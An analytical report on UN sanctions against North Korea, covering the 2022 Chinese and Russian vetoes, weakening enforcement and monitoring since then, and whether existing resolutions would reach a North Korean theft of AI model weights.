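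*North Korea, China, Russia Converge Positions* (Masterson, 2020) says the draft would also have exempted industrial machinery and vehicles used to build infrastructure, provided that North Korea could not divert them to its weapons programmes. The draft called for a return to the Six-Party Talks or a similar format, and suggested a formal declaration or peace treaty to end the Korean War. Three pages of annexes listed goods to be freed from sanctions, including bulldozers. But as SpaceWar noted, the text did not say exactly what North Korea would have to do in exchange. At the Hanoi summit, North Korea had at least offered to dismantle its Yongbyon nuclear complex.

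China and Russia had economic as well as diplomatic reasons for proposing sanctions relief. Anthony Rinna, a specialist in relations between Russia and Korea, told Smith (2019) that relief would help China's plan to revive its north-eastern provinces and Russia's interests in its Far East, chiefly railways and North Korean labour. Artyom Lukin, a scholar in Vladivostok, told Smith that the two governments had probably coordinated the text with Pyongyang. Other analysts in the article, *U.S.-led pressure fractures as China, Russia push for North Korea sanctions relief*, saw the proposal as an attempt to stop North Korea from resuming its nuclear and ICBM tests. The United States called relief premature, and the draft never came to a vote.

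China and Russia tried again to ease the sanctions on 29 October 2021. Their new draft kept the relief for statues, seafood, textiles and workers, and would also have removed the cap on refined oil, according to The National's *China and Russia push to lift UN sanctions on North Korea* (2021). North Korea could then have resumed selling textiles abroad, one of its largest exports, and would have been free of the Council's main limit on its fuel.

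In the preamble, China and Russia justified the relief by pointing out that North Korea had not tested a nuclear device since September 2017 and had observed its moratorium since April 2018. *China, Russia Propose North Korea Sanctions Relief* (Davenport, 2021) notes that the preamble left out the shorter-range missiles North Korea had recently tested, some of which could carry nuclear warheads, and satellite evidence that it was still enriching uranium. The US mission replied that North Korea had taken "no steps to comply" with the Council's demands on its weapons programmes. Six months later, the United States proposed its own resolution, which would have halved a cap on refined oil that China and Russia wanted to abolish.

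### Had the Council kept its side of the bargain?

China and Russia can make a reasonable case that the Council had not kept its side of the 2017 resolutions. The resolutions they voted for that year imposed severe sanctions, but also called for talks and promised to "strengthen, modify, suspend or lift" the measures in light of North Korea's compliance. North Korea then went more than four years without testing a nuclear weapon or an intercontinental ballistic missile, the tests that had most alarmed the Council. The Council lifted none of its main sanctions in return. Davenport mentions one small exception, from November 2018, when it allowed a survey for an inter-Korean railway.

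Zhang told the Council in 2022 that its resolutions were "an integral whole" and that governments should not apply the sanctions while neglecting the political settlement. Liu Jieyi, then China's ambassador, said much the same in August 2017 when he voted for sanctions, so Zhang did not invent the principle to excuse the veto. The Beijing-based scholar Zhao Tong thinks China and Russia genuinely see North Korea's weapons as a response to American threats. A government with that view could conclude that sanctions had brought North Korea into negotiations and that Washington had then wasted the opportunity.

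The United States responds that North Korea had paused some tests but had not complied. The Council required it to stop all ballistic missile launches and abandon its nuclear programme, but Japan counted at least 60 launches between 2019 and June 2022. Haggard points out that the Council had demanded a halt to testing since 2006, so partly meeting that demand was hardly a concession.

The United States had also made a concession after the Singapore summit, when Trump suspended some large exercises with South Korea, as China and Russia had long asked. Joe Biden's administration repeatedly offered to meet without preconditions, and its delegate told the General Assembly in June 2022 that it was "more than prepared to discuss easing sanctions" to achieve denuclearisation (The Korea Times (2022)). But it had not published any specific offer of sanctions relief, so China could still complain that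 Washington was offering only to talk about concessions.

China and Russia's argument for sanctions relief became weaker when North Korea launched an ICBM in March 2022. Their 2021 draft had justified relief by North Korea's moratorium, which the launch ended, yet they kept promoting the same draft during the negotiations that April. Their grievance about 2018 may explain why they no longer trusted the United States to reward restraint, but it does not explain why North Korea should have received the same relief after abandoning that restraint.

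### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is an obvious explanation for its veto. In 2017 Russia may have hoped that cooperating on North Korea would discourage the United States from isolating it. By May 2022 Western governments had imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia, and it had little to gain from cooperating. Yeo (2022), in *Why further sanctions against North Korea could be tough to add*, argues that the sanctions on Russia made it eager to undercut American efforts against North Korea. Lukin said that Russia regarded the war in Ukraine as a proxy war with the United States. He thought the two countries still shared an interest in disarming North Korea but could hardly work together on it.

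The war in Ukraine cannot fully explain the refusal, because China and Russia were already obstructing action against North Korea before Russia invaded. In October 2021 they opposed a French proposal for a Council statement on North Korea's missile tests. In January 2022, after another series of launches, the United States asked the 1718 Committee to sanction five North Koreans, and both blocked the request. They also opposed a few points for the press urging North Korea to comply and return to talks, according to Security Council Report's *February 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022).

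But none of this shows how China and Russia would have voted after an ICBM launch. The missiles of late 2021 and January 2022 had shorter ranges, and similar launches had not always led to sanctions. In 2019 the analyst Daniel DePetris thought it "reasonably safe to assume" that another ICBM or nuclear test would make the two countries reconsider. The launch that could have tested his forecast came a month after the invasion of Ukraine, so the two effects cannot be completely separated.

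The invasion did not end all cooperation either, since Russia voted a month later to renew the Panel of Experts' mandate.

### China's rivalry with the United States

Relations between China and the United States had also worsened since 2017. In 2018, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Shifting Roles on the Korean Peninsula* asked how Washington could persuade China to keep up economic pressure on North Korea during a trade war. By 2022 the two countries were also in dispute over military alliances and technology. Haggard described the result as a "new Cold War divide" and expected no help from Beijing or Moscow.

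Zhao told Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Security Council split spells end of an era for U.S.-led sanctions*, that China "could have abstained" but used the veto to show its growing resentment of Washington. Russia had made its opposition clear, so the resolution would have failed anyway. An abstention would have protected North Korea equally well and drawn less criticism of China. China must therefore have had a further aim in vetoing it, whether to rebuke the United States, support Russia or reassure Pyongyang.

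The rivalry explains the public veto better than it explains China's wish to ease sanctions. China first suggested easing them on the day of the Singapore summit, when relations between Washington and Pyongyang were improving and Beijing was praising both. China's position had therefore changed before the rivalry became as severe as it was in 2022.

### Missiles without a nuclear test

North Korea did not test a nuclear device in 2022, despite repeated warnings that it was about to. Lukin said that China, and especially Russia, regarded a nuclear test as far more serious than a missile launch.

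This difference matters less than it seems. The Council passed two of its three major 2017 resolutions in response to missile launches, and the August one came eleven months after North Korea's previous nuclear test. Under the trigger clause, an ICBM launch was also reason enough for the Council to act.

Yeo doubted that even a nuclear test would have restored unanimity in 2022, given how firmly China and Russia had defended their vetoes. Lukin's point suggests that Yeo may have been too pessimistic. A new test might have produced a condemnation or a small cut in oil supplies, but it would not by itself have recreated the other pressures of 2017.

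### The missing threat

In 2017 China had reason to fear that blocking sanctions would lead to war or to American penalties on its banks. DIIS's *Sanctions are an important tool in China's North Korea diplomacy* describes American military threats and Trump's openness to talks as parts of one strategy that led to the Singapore summit.

The Biden administration offered talks and did not threaten to attack. It sent an aircraft carrier group towards Korea in April 2022, and Nebenzia complained of "threatening statements" during Biden's visit to Asia, but these were familiar forms of deterrence. China could expect a veto to bring more American exercises and more cooperation between Washington, Seoul and Tokyo, but had little reason to expect an invasion.

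The threat of US financial sanctions had also weakened. In January 2022 the United States sanctioned six North Koreans, one Russian and a Russian firm, a much milder step than cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States had already imposed on it many of the sanctions it might otherwise have threatened over North Korea.

North Korea resumed long-range tests in 2022, but without the same danger of war, and China did not support new sanctions. This supports Hong's argument that China puts real pressure on North Korea mainly when war looms or its own economy is at risk. If China had voted yes in 2017 mainly because it disliked the tests, it should have been willing to do so again in 2022. The evidence is not conclusive, because relations with the United States had also deteriorated by then and China had watched the 2018 talks fail.

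### Would either country have vetoed alone?

China would probably have opposed the American draft even if Russia had been willing to accept it. It had been calling for sanctions relief since 2018, and in January 2022 it blocked the American request for new sanctions listings before Russia did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China, Russia block US push for UN sanctions on N. Korea* (2022). GMA Network's *China, Russia delays US bid to sanction North Koreans at UN* reported that China said it needed more time to study the proposal, while Russia said it wanted more evidence.

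It is less clear whether China would have cast a public veto without Russia, whose support made refusal much easier. Blocking names in the committee happens behind closed doors and carries little political risk. With a lone veto, China would have blocked a resolution that all fourteen other members supported and that carried out a promise China had made in 2017. China had not vetoed anything without Russia since 1999. It would more likely have bargained in private for a weaker resolution, as it did in 2017, or abstained if the oil cuts were small enough.

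Russia's position is harder to judge. In 2017 it had followed China, reportedly at the urging of Chinese diplomats, and a yes vote from China in 2022 might have persuaded it to abstain. Russia needed Chinese goodwill even more in 2022 than in 2017, but it also had a new quarrel with every Western member of the Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts while China abstained, which shows that it would eventually act without China. By then, however, Russia was also buying North Korean arms for the war, and there is no comparable evidence that it had this interest in May 2022.

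### The two years compared

The last column shows whether each difference should have made agreement easier or harder in 2022.

| Condition | 2017 | 2022 | Agreement in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation | ICBM launches and a nuclear test | ICBM launches; no nuclear test | Somewhat harder |
| American military threat | Public talk of war | Deterrence and offers of talks | Harder |
| American financial threat | Penalties threatened against Chinese banks | Few new penalties over North Korea; Russia already under heavy sanctions | Harder |
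| US–China relations | Disputes over THAAD and trade, which China kept apart from its vote | Wider rivalry, which China linked to Korea | Harder |
| US–Russia relations | Poor since 2014, with some hope of improvement | Broken by the invasion of Ukraine | Much harder for Russia |
| Prospect of talks | No talks, but the US had given the "four no's" and had not yet tried a summit | Two failed summits; American offers unanswered | Harder |
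| Severity of the text | Bans on major exports and an 89 per cent cut in refined oil | A 25 per cent cut in oil, including the first cut in crude, and a tobacco ban | Easier overall |
| Cost to China | Loss of much of its trade with North Korea | Smaller oil and tobacco sales | Easier |
| Cost to Russia | Loss of North Korean workers, softened by a delay; coal project exempt | Little further trade to lose; possible harm to the coal project | Easier |

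The cost of the proposed sanctions to China and Russia therefore cannot explain the vetoes. Both countries had accepted far more costly sanctions in 2017, and in 2022 they did not try to negotiate milder ones. North Korea's provocation was also serious enough to justify new sanctions by the standard the two countries had set themselves.

China probably refused mainly because the American military threat had disappeared. That threat had been its main reason to prefer another round of sanctions to a deadlock, and the timing of China's first calls for sanctions relief fits this explanation. The failed summits gave China a respectable argument for relief. Its rivalry with Washington helps explain why it voted no when an abstention would have been enough.

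The war in Ukraine explains more of Russia's refusal than of China's. Russia had supported sanctions relief for years before the invasion, but it had also been willing to defer to China and to hope for some reward from Washington. After February 2022 it no longer had that hope, and China was not asking it to vote for new sanctions.

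## How far have the sanctions been enforced, and who monitors them now?

China and Russia have refused new sanctions since 2022, but the resolutions they supported in 2017 still bind them. The Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions. Chinese customs seem to have applied the export bans strictly at first. Since then, smuggling has continued, tens of thousands of North Koreans have kept working abroad, and Russia has ended the UN's own monitoring.

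### Trade and smuggling after 2017

China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by 89 per cent in the year to March 2018, which could hardly have happened if Chinese officials had ignored the bans. In *China's Reluctance on Sanctions Enforcement in North Korea* (2018), the RAND analyst Derek Grossman credited China with cutting this trade but expected it to stop short of anything that might bring down the North Korean regime. He advised Washington to complain publicly if it found evidence that China was easing enforcement. Just before he wrote, a South Korean news report had said that China had possibly sold North Korea oil in breach of the resolutions, which Beijing denied.

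Customs figures record only what traders declare. Much of the smuggling happens by ship-to-ship transfer, in which a tanker meets a North Korean ship offshore and pumps its fuel across without entering a North Korean port. These transfers get around the cap on refined oil, which depends on sellers reporting their sales. In July 2018 the United States told the 1718 Committee that North Korea had already exceeded that year's cap this way, and asked the committee to halt all further sales. China and Russia held up the request, wanting more evidence. Nobody knows the volume transferred, because any estimate depends on how full the tankers were.

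Enforcement was already patchy when the Panel of Experts was at work, and the Panel found evasion in many other areas. Its early 2019 report, summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*, described North Korean attempts to supply small arms through foreign intermediaries to Libya, Sudan and the Houthi rebels in Yemen. The Panel was also investigating gold mining in Congo and the sale of fishing rights. It called the financial sanctions "some of the most poorly implemented and actively evaded measures".

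### Russia ends the Panel's mandate

On 28 March 2024 the Council voted on renewing the Panel for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The Panel stopped work on 30 April.

Russia's stated reasons, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026), were that the Panel was no longer doing its job and that the sanctions were outdated, burdened the population and had failed in their aims. Russia and China both wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year, and China asked it to consider their 2021 draft on easing them. In April 2026, Russia told the Council that making the sanctions open-ended had been a grave error, as recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026), a machine transcript of the meeting.

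Russia reasonably complains that the Council reviews some other sanctions at least once a year but never has to review those on North Korea. But Russia voted for every one of these open-ended resolutions. Its veto left the sanctions open-ended and removed the only part that had an end date.

Several other members, including the United States, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea, instead linked the veto to Russia's purchases of North Korean arms, which the Council had banned in 2009. In an April 2026 speech to the Council, *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, Britain's representative said that Russia had wanted to hide its own erosion of the sanctions, and that the veto had made way for closer military ties with North Korea. The timing supports this explanation. Russia voted to renew the Panel in March 2022, a month after invading Ukraine, and did not block its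 renewal in 2023. According to the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that studies satellite images and shipping data, Russian ships under sanctions began carrying ammunition from North Korea in mid-2023 and have since moved between 8 and 11 million rounds. In Arab News' *US denounces Russian obstruction in UN sanctions on North Korea*, an American diplomat put the deliveries since late 2023 at more than 24,000 containers of munitions and related material and over 100 ballistic missiles.

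Russia had complained about the sanctions before it began buying North Korean arms, but it had still tolerated the Panel. The purchases gave it a new reason to object to an official body that would investigate them and publish its findings. Nobody outside the Russian government can prove that this was the motive, but it explains why Russia acted in 2024 and not earlier.

In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty. Article 4 commits each country to help the other militarily if it is attacked. Russia told the Council in April 2026 that North Korean soldiers had fought Ukrainian forces under this article. A South Korean state research institute, cited in Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), counted 21,000 of these troops in four deployments up to December 2025.

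Russia had little to lose from the 2017 sanctions, which made it easier to vote for them. If it enforced them now, it would lose North Korean shells, missiles, soldiers and workers in the middle of a war. Russia and North Korea have also been planning for the longer term. Russia's defence minister reportedly went to Pyongyang in April 2026 to negotiate military cooperation for 2027 to 2031, and in July the first road bridge between the two countries was nearly complete, according to Security Council Report.

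### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024, eleven states formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which took over the Panel's work. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The MSMT's first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. Its second, in October 2025, covered hacking and IT workers, and its third, in September 2026, covered North Korean labour abroad.

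The MSMT has no UN mandate, and its reports are not UN documents. Russia told the Council that forming it circumvented the Charter, and called its work disinformation. But nothing in the Charter stops governments from investigating breaches of a resolution and publishing what they learn. France pointed out that paragraph 41 of resolution 2270, which Russia supported in 2016, calls on states to share such information, though it also said that the MSMT was no substitute for the Panel.

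The Panel and the MSMT differ mainly in authority. The Panel included a Chinese and a Russian expert, so its findings carried weight with governments that distrusted Washington. The MSMT consists of the United States and countries close to it. According to Security Council Report, some Council members seem to feel that it lacks the standing of a body the Council has created. In April 2026 Liberia proposed a compromise in which the Council would set up an interim body within six months, even if that body did not immediately replicate the Panel. It would gather information from governments, UN agencies and credible outside researchers. The Council would have to approve this, so Russia could veto it too.

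The MSMT's reports have still had some effect. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes how Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina responded to the October 2025 report, which the headline wrongly attributes to the UN. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering the workers' earnings and froze some assets. All four governments were willing to act once they had the information. China and Russia host nearly all of the workers, and there is little sign that they lack information.

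### North Korean workers in China and Russia

Resolution 2397 required states to send North Korean workers home by 22 December 2019. Weeks later North Korea closed its borders against COVID-19, which made it hard for anyone to return. The closure can account for some of the delay, but not for the new workers who have arrived since. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, and that about 10,000 new workers arrived there between January 2025 and January 2026. It forecasts that the number in China will grow.

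The table compares the new estimates with those the United States gave when the Council passed the resolution.

| | American estimate, 2017 | MSMT estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in China | about 50,000 | 20,000–70,000 |
| Workers in Russia | about 30,000 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Workers in all countries | nearly 100,000 | 35,600–101,280 |
| Annual income for the North Korean government | more than $500 million | $450–800 million (in 2025) |

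Estimates of the expulsion order's effect range from no change in the total number of North Korean workers abroad to a fall of nearly two thirds. The range is wide because of China, where the highest figure is three and a half times the lowest.

The MSMT based its estimates on information from its member governments and on public sources. It says it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used, but has high confidence in its conclusions. It notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that contained new and substantive information. Readers cannot check the intelligence behind the numbers, which is a weakness because all eleven member governments are critics of North Korea.

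The lowest estimates of the number of North Korean workers abroad and of their income seem inconsistent. The MSMT puts the average wage of a North Korean in Russia at $7,500 a year, so 15,000 to 30,000 workers there would earn between $113 million and $225 million. The rest of the income must come almost entirely from China. If both of the lowest estimates were right, each worker outside Russia would have to bring in about $16,000 a year, which seems too much because the MSMT also says that wages in Russia can be up to five times those in China.

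Either the true number of workers is well above the minimum, or a small group earns far more than the others. That group is probably IT workers, who can make up to $10,000 a month according to the MSMT. The US Treasury has given a similar example from Russia, where six IT workers earned more than $750,000 for one North Korean organisation from 2025 on, or about $125,000 each.

North Korean workers in Russia work in construction, farming and steelmaking, and some assemble military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The Straits Times' *Russia taps North Korean workers to make drones under fake visas* (2026) reported that Russia uses these drones against Ukraine. Many of the workers enter on student visas. Akinai's *Eleven Countries and EU Issue Joint Statement on North Korea Sanctions* (2026, in Japanese) reported that Russia changed its law in 2020 to let foreigners work on such visas, and that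 the MSMT regards this as a way to disguise labourers as students. The American draft resolution vetoed in 2022 would have closed this gap.

The workers put in 12 to 18 hours a day, six or seven days a week, and the North Korean authorities take 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. In some cases the state demands more than a worker has earned, leaving the worker in debt. Those who defect risk reprisals against their families. In a joint statement republished in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026), the eleven governments reported these findings and asked the Council to restore the Panel in its old form.

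North Korea rejected the report within a week. Its foreign ministry described the work as normal, mutually beneficial cooperation and accused the MSMT of fabrication, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026). It also called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group", as Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. But if the workers are there, mutual benefit would not make the arrangement legal, because the resolution bans North Koreans from earning income abroad, with few exceptions.

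On 28 October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued another joint statement, welcoming new sanctions that the United States, Australia and the EU had imposed that month over North Korea's workers, hacking and military cooperation with Russia. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026) notes that they urged all UN members, especially the Council's permanent members, to apply the resolutions in full. The same day the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation in connection with IT workers.

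These are national sanctions, which freeze assets in the country that imposes them and bar its citizens from dealing with the targets. They cannot directly stop a rouble payment between a Russian employer and a North Korean agency. North Korea replied that the statement was an attempt to avoid admitting a "strategic failure" and that sanctions would never change its position as a nuclear state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

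### The coal trade

North Korea has also continued to export coal, although the Council banned all its coal exports in August 2017. In June 2026 the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and the British research group Data Desk reported that the trade had rebounded. They counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) gives these figures and adds that more than 3,000 of the ships in 2025 were at Nampo, the main port for coal.

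The count is only indirect evidence about coal, because it includes every large cargo ship, whatever it carried. The two groups say that the trade accelerated after Russia's veto, but comparing 2019 with 2025 cannot show when the increase happened, and North Korea closed and reopened its borders in between. The groups also report that ships under sanctions made four visits to foreign ports in 2019 and up to 25 in 2025, but this comparison has the same limitation.

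South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, and suspects that traders forged papers to pass it off as Russian. If so, Chinese customs figures would count North Korean coal as an import from Russia. The Citizens' Alliance calls the estimate a "bare minimum", since a 39,000-ton bulk carrier could move that much coal in fewer than 40 loads. That comparison is a little misleading, because most of the ships that researchers have caught loading coal are much smaller.

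Even 1.5 million tonnes is a serious breach of a complete ban, but it is only a fifth of what North Korea could legally sell each year under the November 2016 cap of 7.5 million tonnes. At the price implied by that cap, about $53 a tonne, the coal would be worth some $80 million, far less than the lowest estimate of what workers abroad bring in. The comparison is rough, because prices have changed since 2016 and smugglers may have to sell cheaply, but it suggests that the ban still costs North Korea a good deal of money despite the evasion.

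The Open Source Centre has gathered more direct evidence on individual ships. Its director, James Byrne, told the Council in April 2026 that five vessels had made eight trips to load coal, iron ore and similar cargo since November 2025. One of them, the Russian-flagged Orion, left Sakhalin on 6 April. Its transponder placed it at Songnim on 18 April, and satellite images from the next day show coal being loaded into its open hold there. Another, the Peaceful 8, broadcast false positions that showed it heading for Russian waters while it was loading coal at Wonsan.

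The American representative said ships like these sailed most notably to China. The Russian delegate attacked Byrne as part of the British military establishment instead of responding to the images. China said it had always fulfilled its international obligations.

### The Iran veto

On 17 September 2026 China and Russia also vetoed a US proposal to extend for a year the mandate of the UN expert panel on Iran sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour and two against, while Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France, Germany and the United Kingdom had restored the Council's sanctions on Iran a year earlier, through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement that required no new vote. The panel had never started work, because the Council had not approved the experts the secretary-general proposed.

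Russia argued that the sanctions on Iran had been restored illegally, so a panel to monitor them had no legal basis. Its legal argument over North Korea was different, and it cannot make this one there because it voted for all of those sanctions. In both cases, the United States said Russia objected because the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between the sanctioned country and its partners.

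China vetoed monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, whereas it had abstained over North Korea. The American war with Iran, then more than six months old, may partly explain the difference. Now that China has shown it too will veto monitoring, the Panel on North Korea is less likely to return. Both sets of sanctions remain in force. France said it would study how to enforce those on Iran, and one possibility is a monitoring group like the MSMT.

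### What the Council and its committee still do

The Council held open meetings on North Korea on 7 May 2025 and 30 April 2026, but Security Council Report records no resolution or presidential statement from either. In recent years, China and Russia have blocked the Council's attempts to respond to missile launches. According to Britain, North Korea launched about 80 ballistic missiles in the two years after Russia's veto.

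The resolutions remain binding. The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the April meeting that the 1718 Committee was still overseeing the sanctions. A Russian deputy foreign minister repeated in Vedomosti's *Russia Favours Reviewing UN Sanctions on North Korea* (2026) that Russia wanted the Council to review the sanctions, which he called inhumane, but Russia has not declared the resolutions void. It says its cooperation with North Korea is consistent with its obligations, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the arms shipments.

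The committee can still add ships to the sanctions list, but only by consensus. In December 2025 the United States proposed listing seven vessels for smuggling. Byrne had named at least five of them to the Council in May 2025, with evidence that they were carrying coal and iron ore abroad. At the end of May 2026 the committee had still not listed any of the seven, according to the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The committee deliberates in private, so it is not publicly known which member was holding up the listings.

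The committee still does some work. On 13 November 2026 it amended its entry on the Mansudae Overseas Project Group, a North Korean company that builds statues and monuments abroad, according to Mr. Sanctions' *November 16, 2026* (2026). China and Russia must at least have raised no objection. But the amendment only updated the details of a company the Council had put on the list in August 2017.

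## Do the existing sanctions cover hacking and stolen AI models?

No resolution adopted by the Council expressly forbids North Korea to steal by hacking, and none deals with AI models. The sanctions target North Korea's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes and the trade that pays for them. They would still cover much of what it would need to use a stolen model, because they limit the chips it can buy, the technical help it can get and the property its intelligence agency can hold abroad. Other governments would have to enforce most of these limits.

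### Does any resolution forbid hacking?

The UN Security Council has repeated its broadest ban several times, including in resolution 2397, which ordered North Korea not to conduct further ballistic missile launches, nuclear tests "or any other provocation". A government could cite that last phrase to argue that stealing an AI model is a breach. But lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the examples before it, which here are weapons tests. The United States seems to have read the phrase narrowly too, because its vetoed 2022 draft repeated it and then added separate bans on launching cruise missiles and on hacking the UN's own computers. If the phrase did not clearly cover cruise missile launches, it is unlikely to cover the theft of an AI model.

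Resolution 2397, which the Council adopted in 2017, does not ban theft by hacking. North Korean hackers had already stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The resolution's list of income that supported the weapons programmes names coal, iron, textiles, seafood, metals and the wages of workers abroad, "among others", which could include stolen money. The 1718 Committee's summary of the measures in force at the end of 2016, in UN Security Council (2016), does not mention hacking.

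In a joint statement that the UK government published with the report, the eleven governments in the MSMT nevertheless say that North Korea violates and evades the resolutions through its cyber operations. Their legal argument is mostly indirect. The hackers work for organisations whose assets states must freeze, the money pays for banned weapons, and many of the IT workers should have left their host countries by 2019. This argument is weaker for a stolen file that North Korea intends to keep and use at home than for stolen money, which somebody abroad usually has to launder.

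### Technology and technical help

Paragraph 8 of resolution 1718 requires states to prevent the supply of certain goods and technology to North Korea. The Council and the committee decide the lists of these items, which cover technology for nuclear weapons, missiles and other weapons of mass destruction, but not general-purpose AI models. The 2022 draft would not have added AI models or any other software.

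The same paragraph bans "technical training, advice, services or assistance" related to the listed items. If a company let a North Korean engineer ask its online model how to make a listed missile part, a strict reader could call the answers technical advice from the company's country. A stolen copy running in Pyongyang would not raise this problem, since nobody abroad would be providing the answers.

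Resolution 2270, of March 2016, is broader. Paragraph 27 extends the supply ban to any item, listed or not, that a state determines could contribute to the weapons programmes or help North Korea evade sanctions. Paragraph 8 extends it to any item, except food and medicine, that a state determines could directly improve the capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. A frontier model might fit both descriptions, because it could help engineers design missiles and hackers write malicious code.

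Under these catch-all clauses, each state decides for itself whether an item could contribute, so China or Russia could judge a general-purpose model harmless. The clauses concern supply, sale and transfer. A government would be in breach if it considered a model dangerous and still let a company sell the weights to North Korea, but the clauses don't address theft. Strict enforcement would also be awkward, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including North Koreans.

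If North Korea needed foreign experts to get the model running, paragraph 11 of resolution 2321 would also apply. The paragraph, reprinted with Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, suspends scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that North Korea officially sponsors, except for medical exchanges. For nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the committee must approve each exception, so any one member can block it.

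Computing is not one of those three fields, so a state that wants to cooperate with North Korea on AI needs only to determine that the work will not contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes and to notify the committee beforehand. Russia could approve such a project itself, though it would be in breach if it did not notify the committee. Other members could dispute Russia's judgment but could not block the project in the committee.

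The rules on teaching are stricter. Resolution 2270 bans training North Koreans in subjects that could help them develop nuclear weapons or the means to deliver them, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science. Resolution 2321 added materials science and four branches of engineering. A university that taught North Korean students to run large models on clusters of chips might well breach the ban.

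### Chips

The most useful existing rule is probably the ban on machinery in paragraph 7 of resolution 2397. States must prohibit the direct or indirect supply to North Korea of "industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". In the HS system, which customs services use to classify goods, code 84 includes computers and servers, and code 85 includes most computer chips. The ban applies to goods that pass through a state's territory or that its nationals sell, wherever they were made.

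A seller would have a weak argument that an AI chip is not "industrial machinery", because the codes are the paragraph's only guide to what that term means, and both chapters are listed without any limit. The Council also included an exception for aircraft spare parts in the same paragraph and could have added one for computers.

A bigger gap in the ban is that it covers only supplies "to the DPRK". If a North Korean organisation rented computing power in a Chinese or Russian data centre, the chips would never enter North Korea and nobody would breach paragraph 7. The organisation could upload its stolen weights and use the model from Pyongyang. Other rules might still forbid the arrangement, depending mainly on who the customer was.

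### The asset freeze

The Council put the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main intelligence agency, on the sanctions list in March 2016. States must freeze its funds and "economic resources" in their territory, along with those of anyone acting on its behalf. They must also stop their citizens and companies from making such resources available to it. Resolution 2270 defines economic resources to include assets of every kind, "tangible or intangible", that could be used to obtain money, goods or services.

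A copy of a frontier model arguably fits that definition, since its holder could earn money by using it or selling access to it. If the RGB kept a copy on a rented server in Malaysia and the Malaysian authorities knew, they would have to freeze it. Renting computing power to the RGB would probably also count as providing an economic resource. But freezing a file is much less effective than freezing a bank account, because the RGB could go on using any other copy of the weights.

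The freeze would be easiest to apply if the RGB carried out the theft. According to the MSMT, the RGB commands North Korea's most capable hacking units, including at least seven groups in its Third Bureau. One member government thinks Kim Jong Un probably has a direct line to the RGB for significant operations. States must also expel anyone they find working for the RGB, which would cover its hackers in China or Russia.

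Other North Korean hackers work for the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and a department of the ruling party. Paragraph 32 of resolution 2270 requires a state to freeze the assets of government and party bodies that are not on the sanctions list only if that state determines that they are associated with banned activities. A host government that did not want to act could decline to make that finding.

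### One theft, step by step

Suppose RGB hackers copy the weights of a frontier model from an American laboratory and store them on a rented server abroad. A trading company in a third country buys AI chips and ships them to North Korea, where foreign engineers help set up the model. The table shows who would breach the sanctions at each step, and also covers renting chips instead of buying them.

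| Act | State concerned | Main provision | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the weights | North Korea | 2397, paragraph 2 | Only on a very wide reading of "any other provocation" |
| The laboratory fails to stop them | United States | 1718, paragraph 8 | Probably not, since a victim of theft has not supplied anything |
| A company stores the copy on its server | Host state | 1718, paragraph 8 | Yes, if the authorities know it belongs to the RGB and do nothing |
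| A trading company ships chips to North Korea | The company's home state | 2397, paragraph 7 | Yes, if the state permits or tolerates the sale |
| The chips pass through another country | Transit state | 2397, paragraph 7 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Foreign engineers help an official North Korean team | The engineers' home state | 2321, paragraph 11 | Yes, unless the state judges the work harmless and notifies the committee first |
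| North Korea rents chips in a foreign data centre | Host state | 1718, paragraph 8 | Yes, if the state knowingly lets a company serve the RGB or its agents; otherwise doubtful |
| Engineers use the model to design missiles | North Korea | 2397, paragraph 2 | Yes, because all work on ballistic missiles is banned, with or without AI |
| Farmers or translators use the model | North Korea | None | No |

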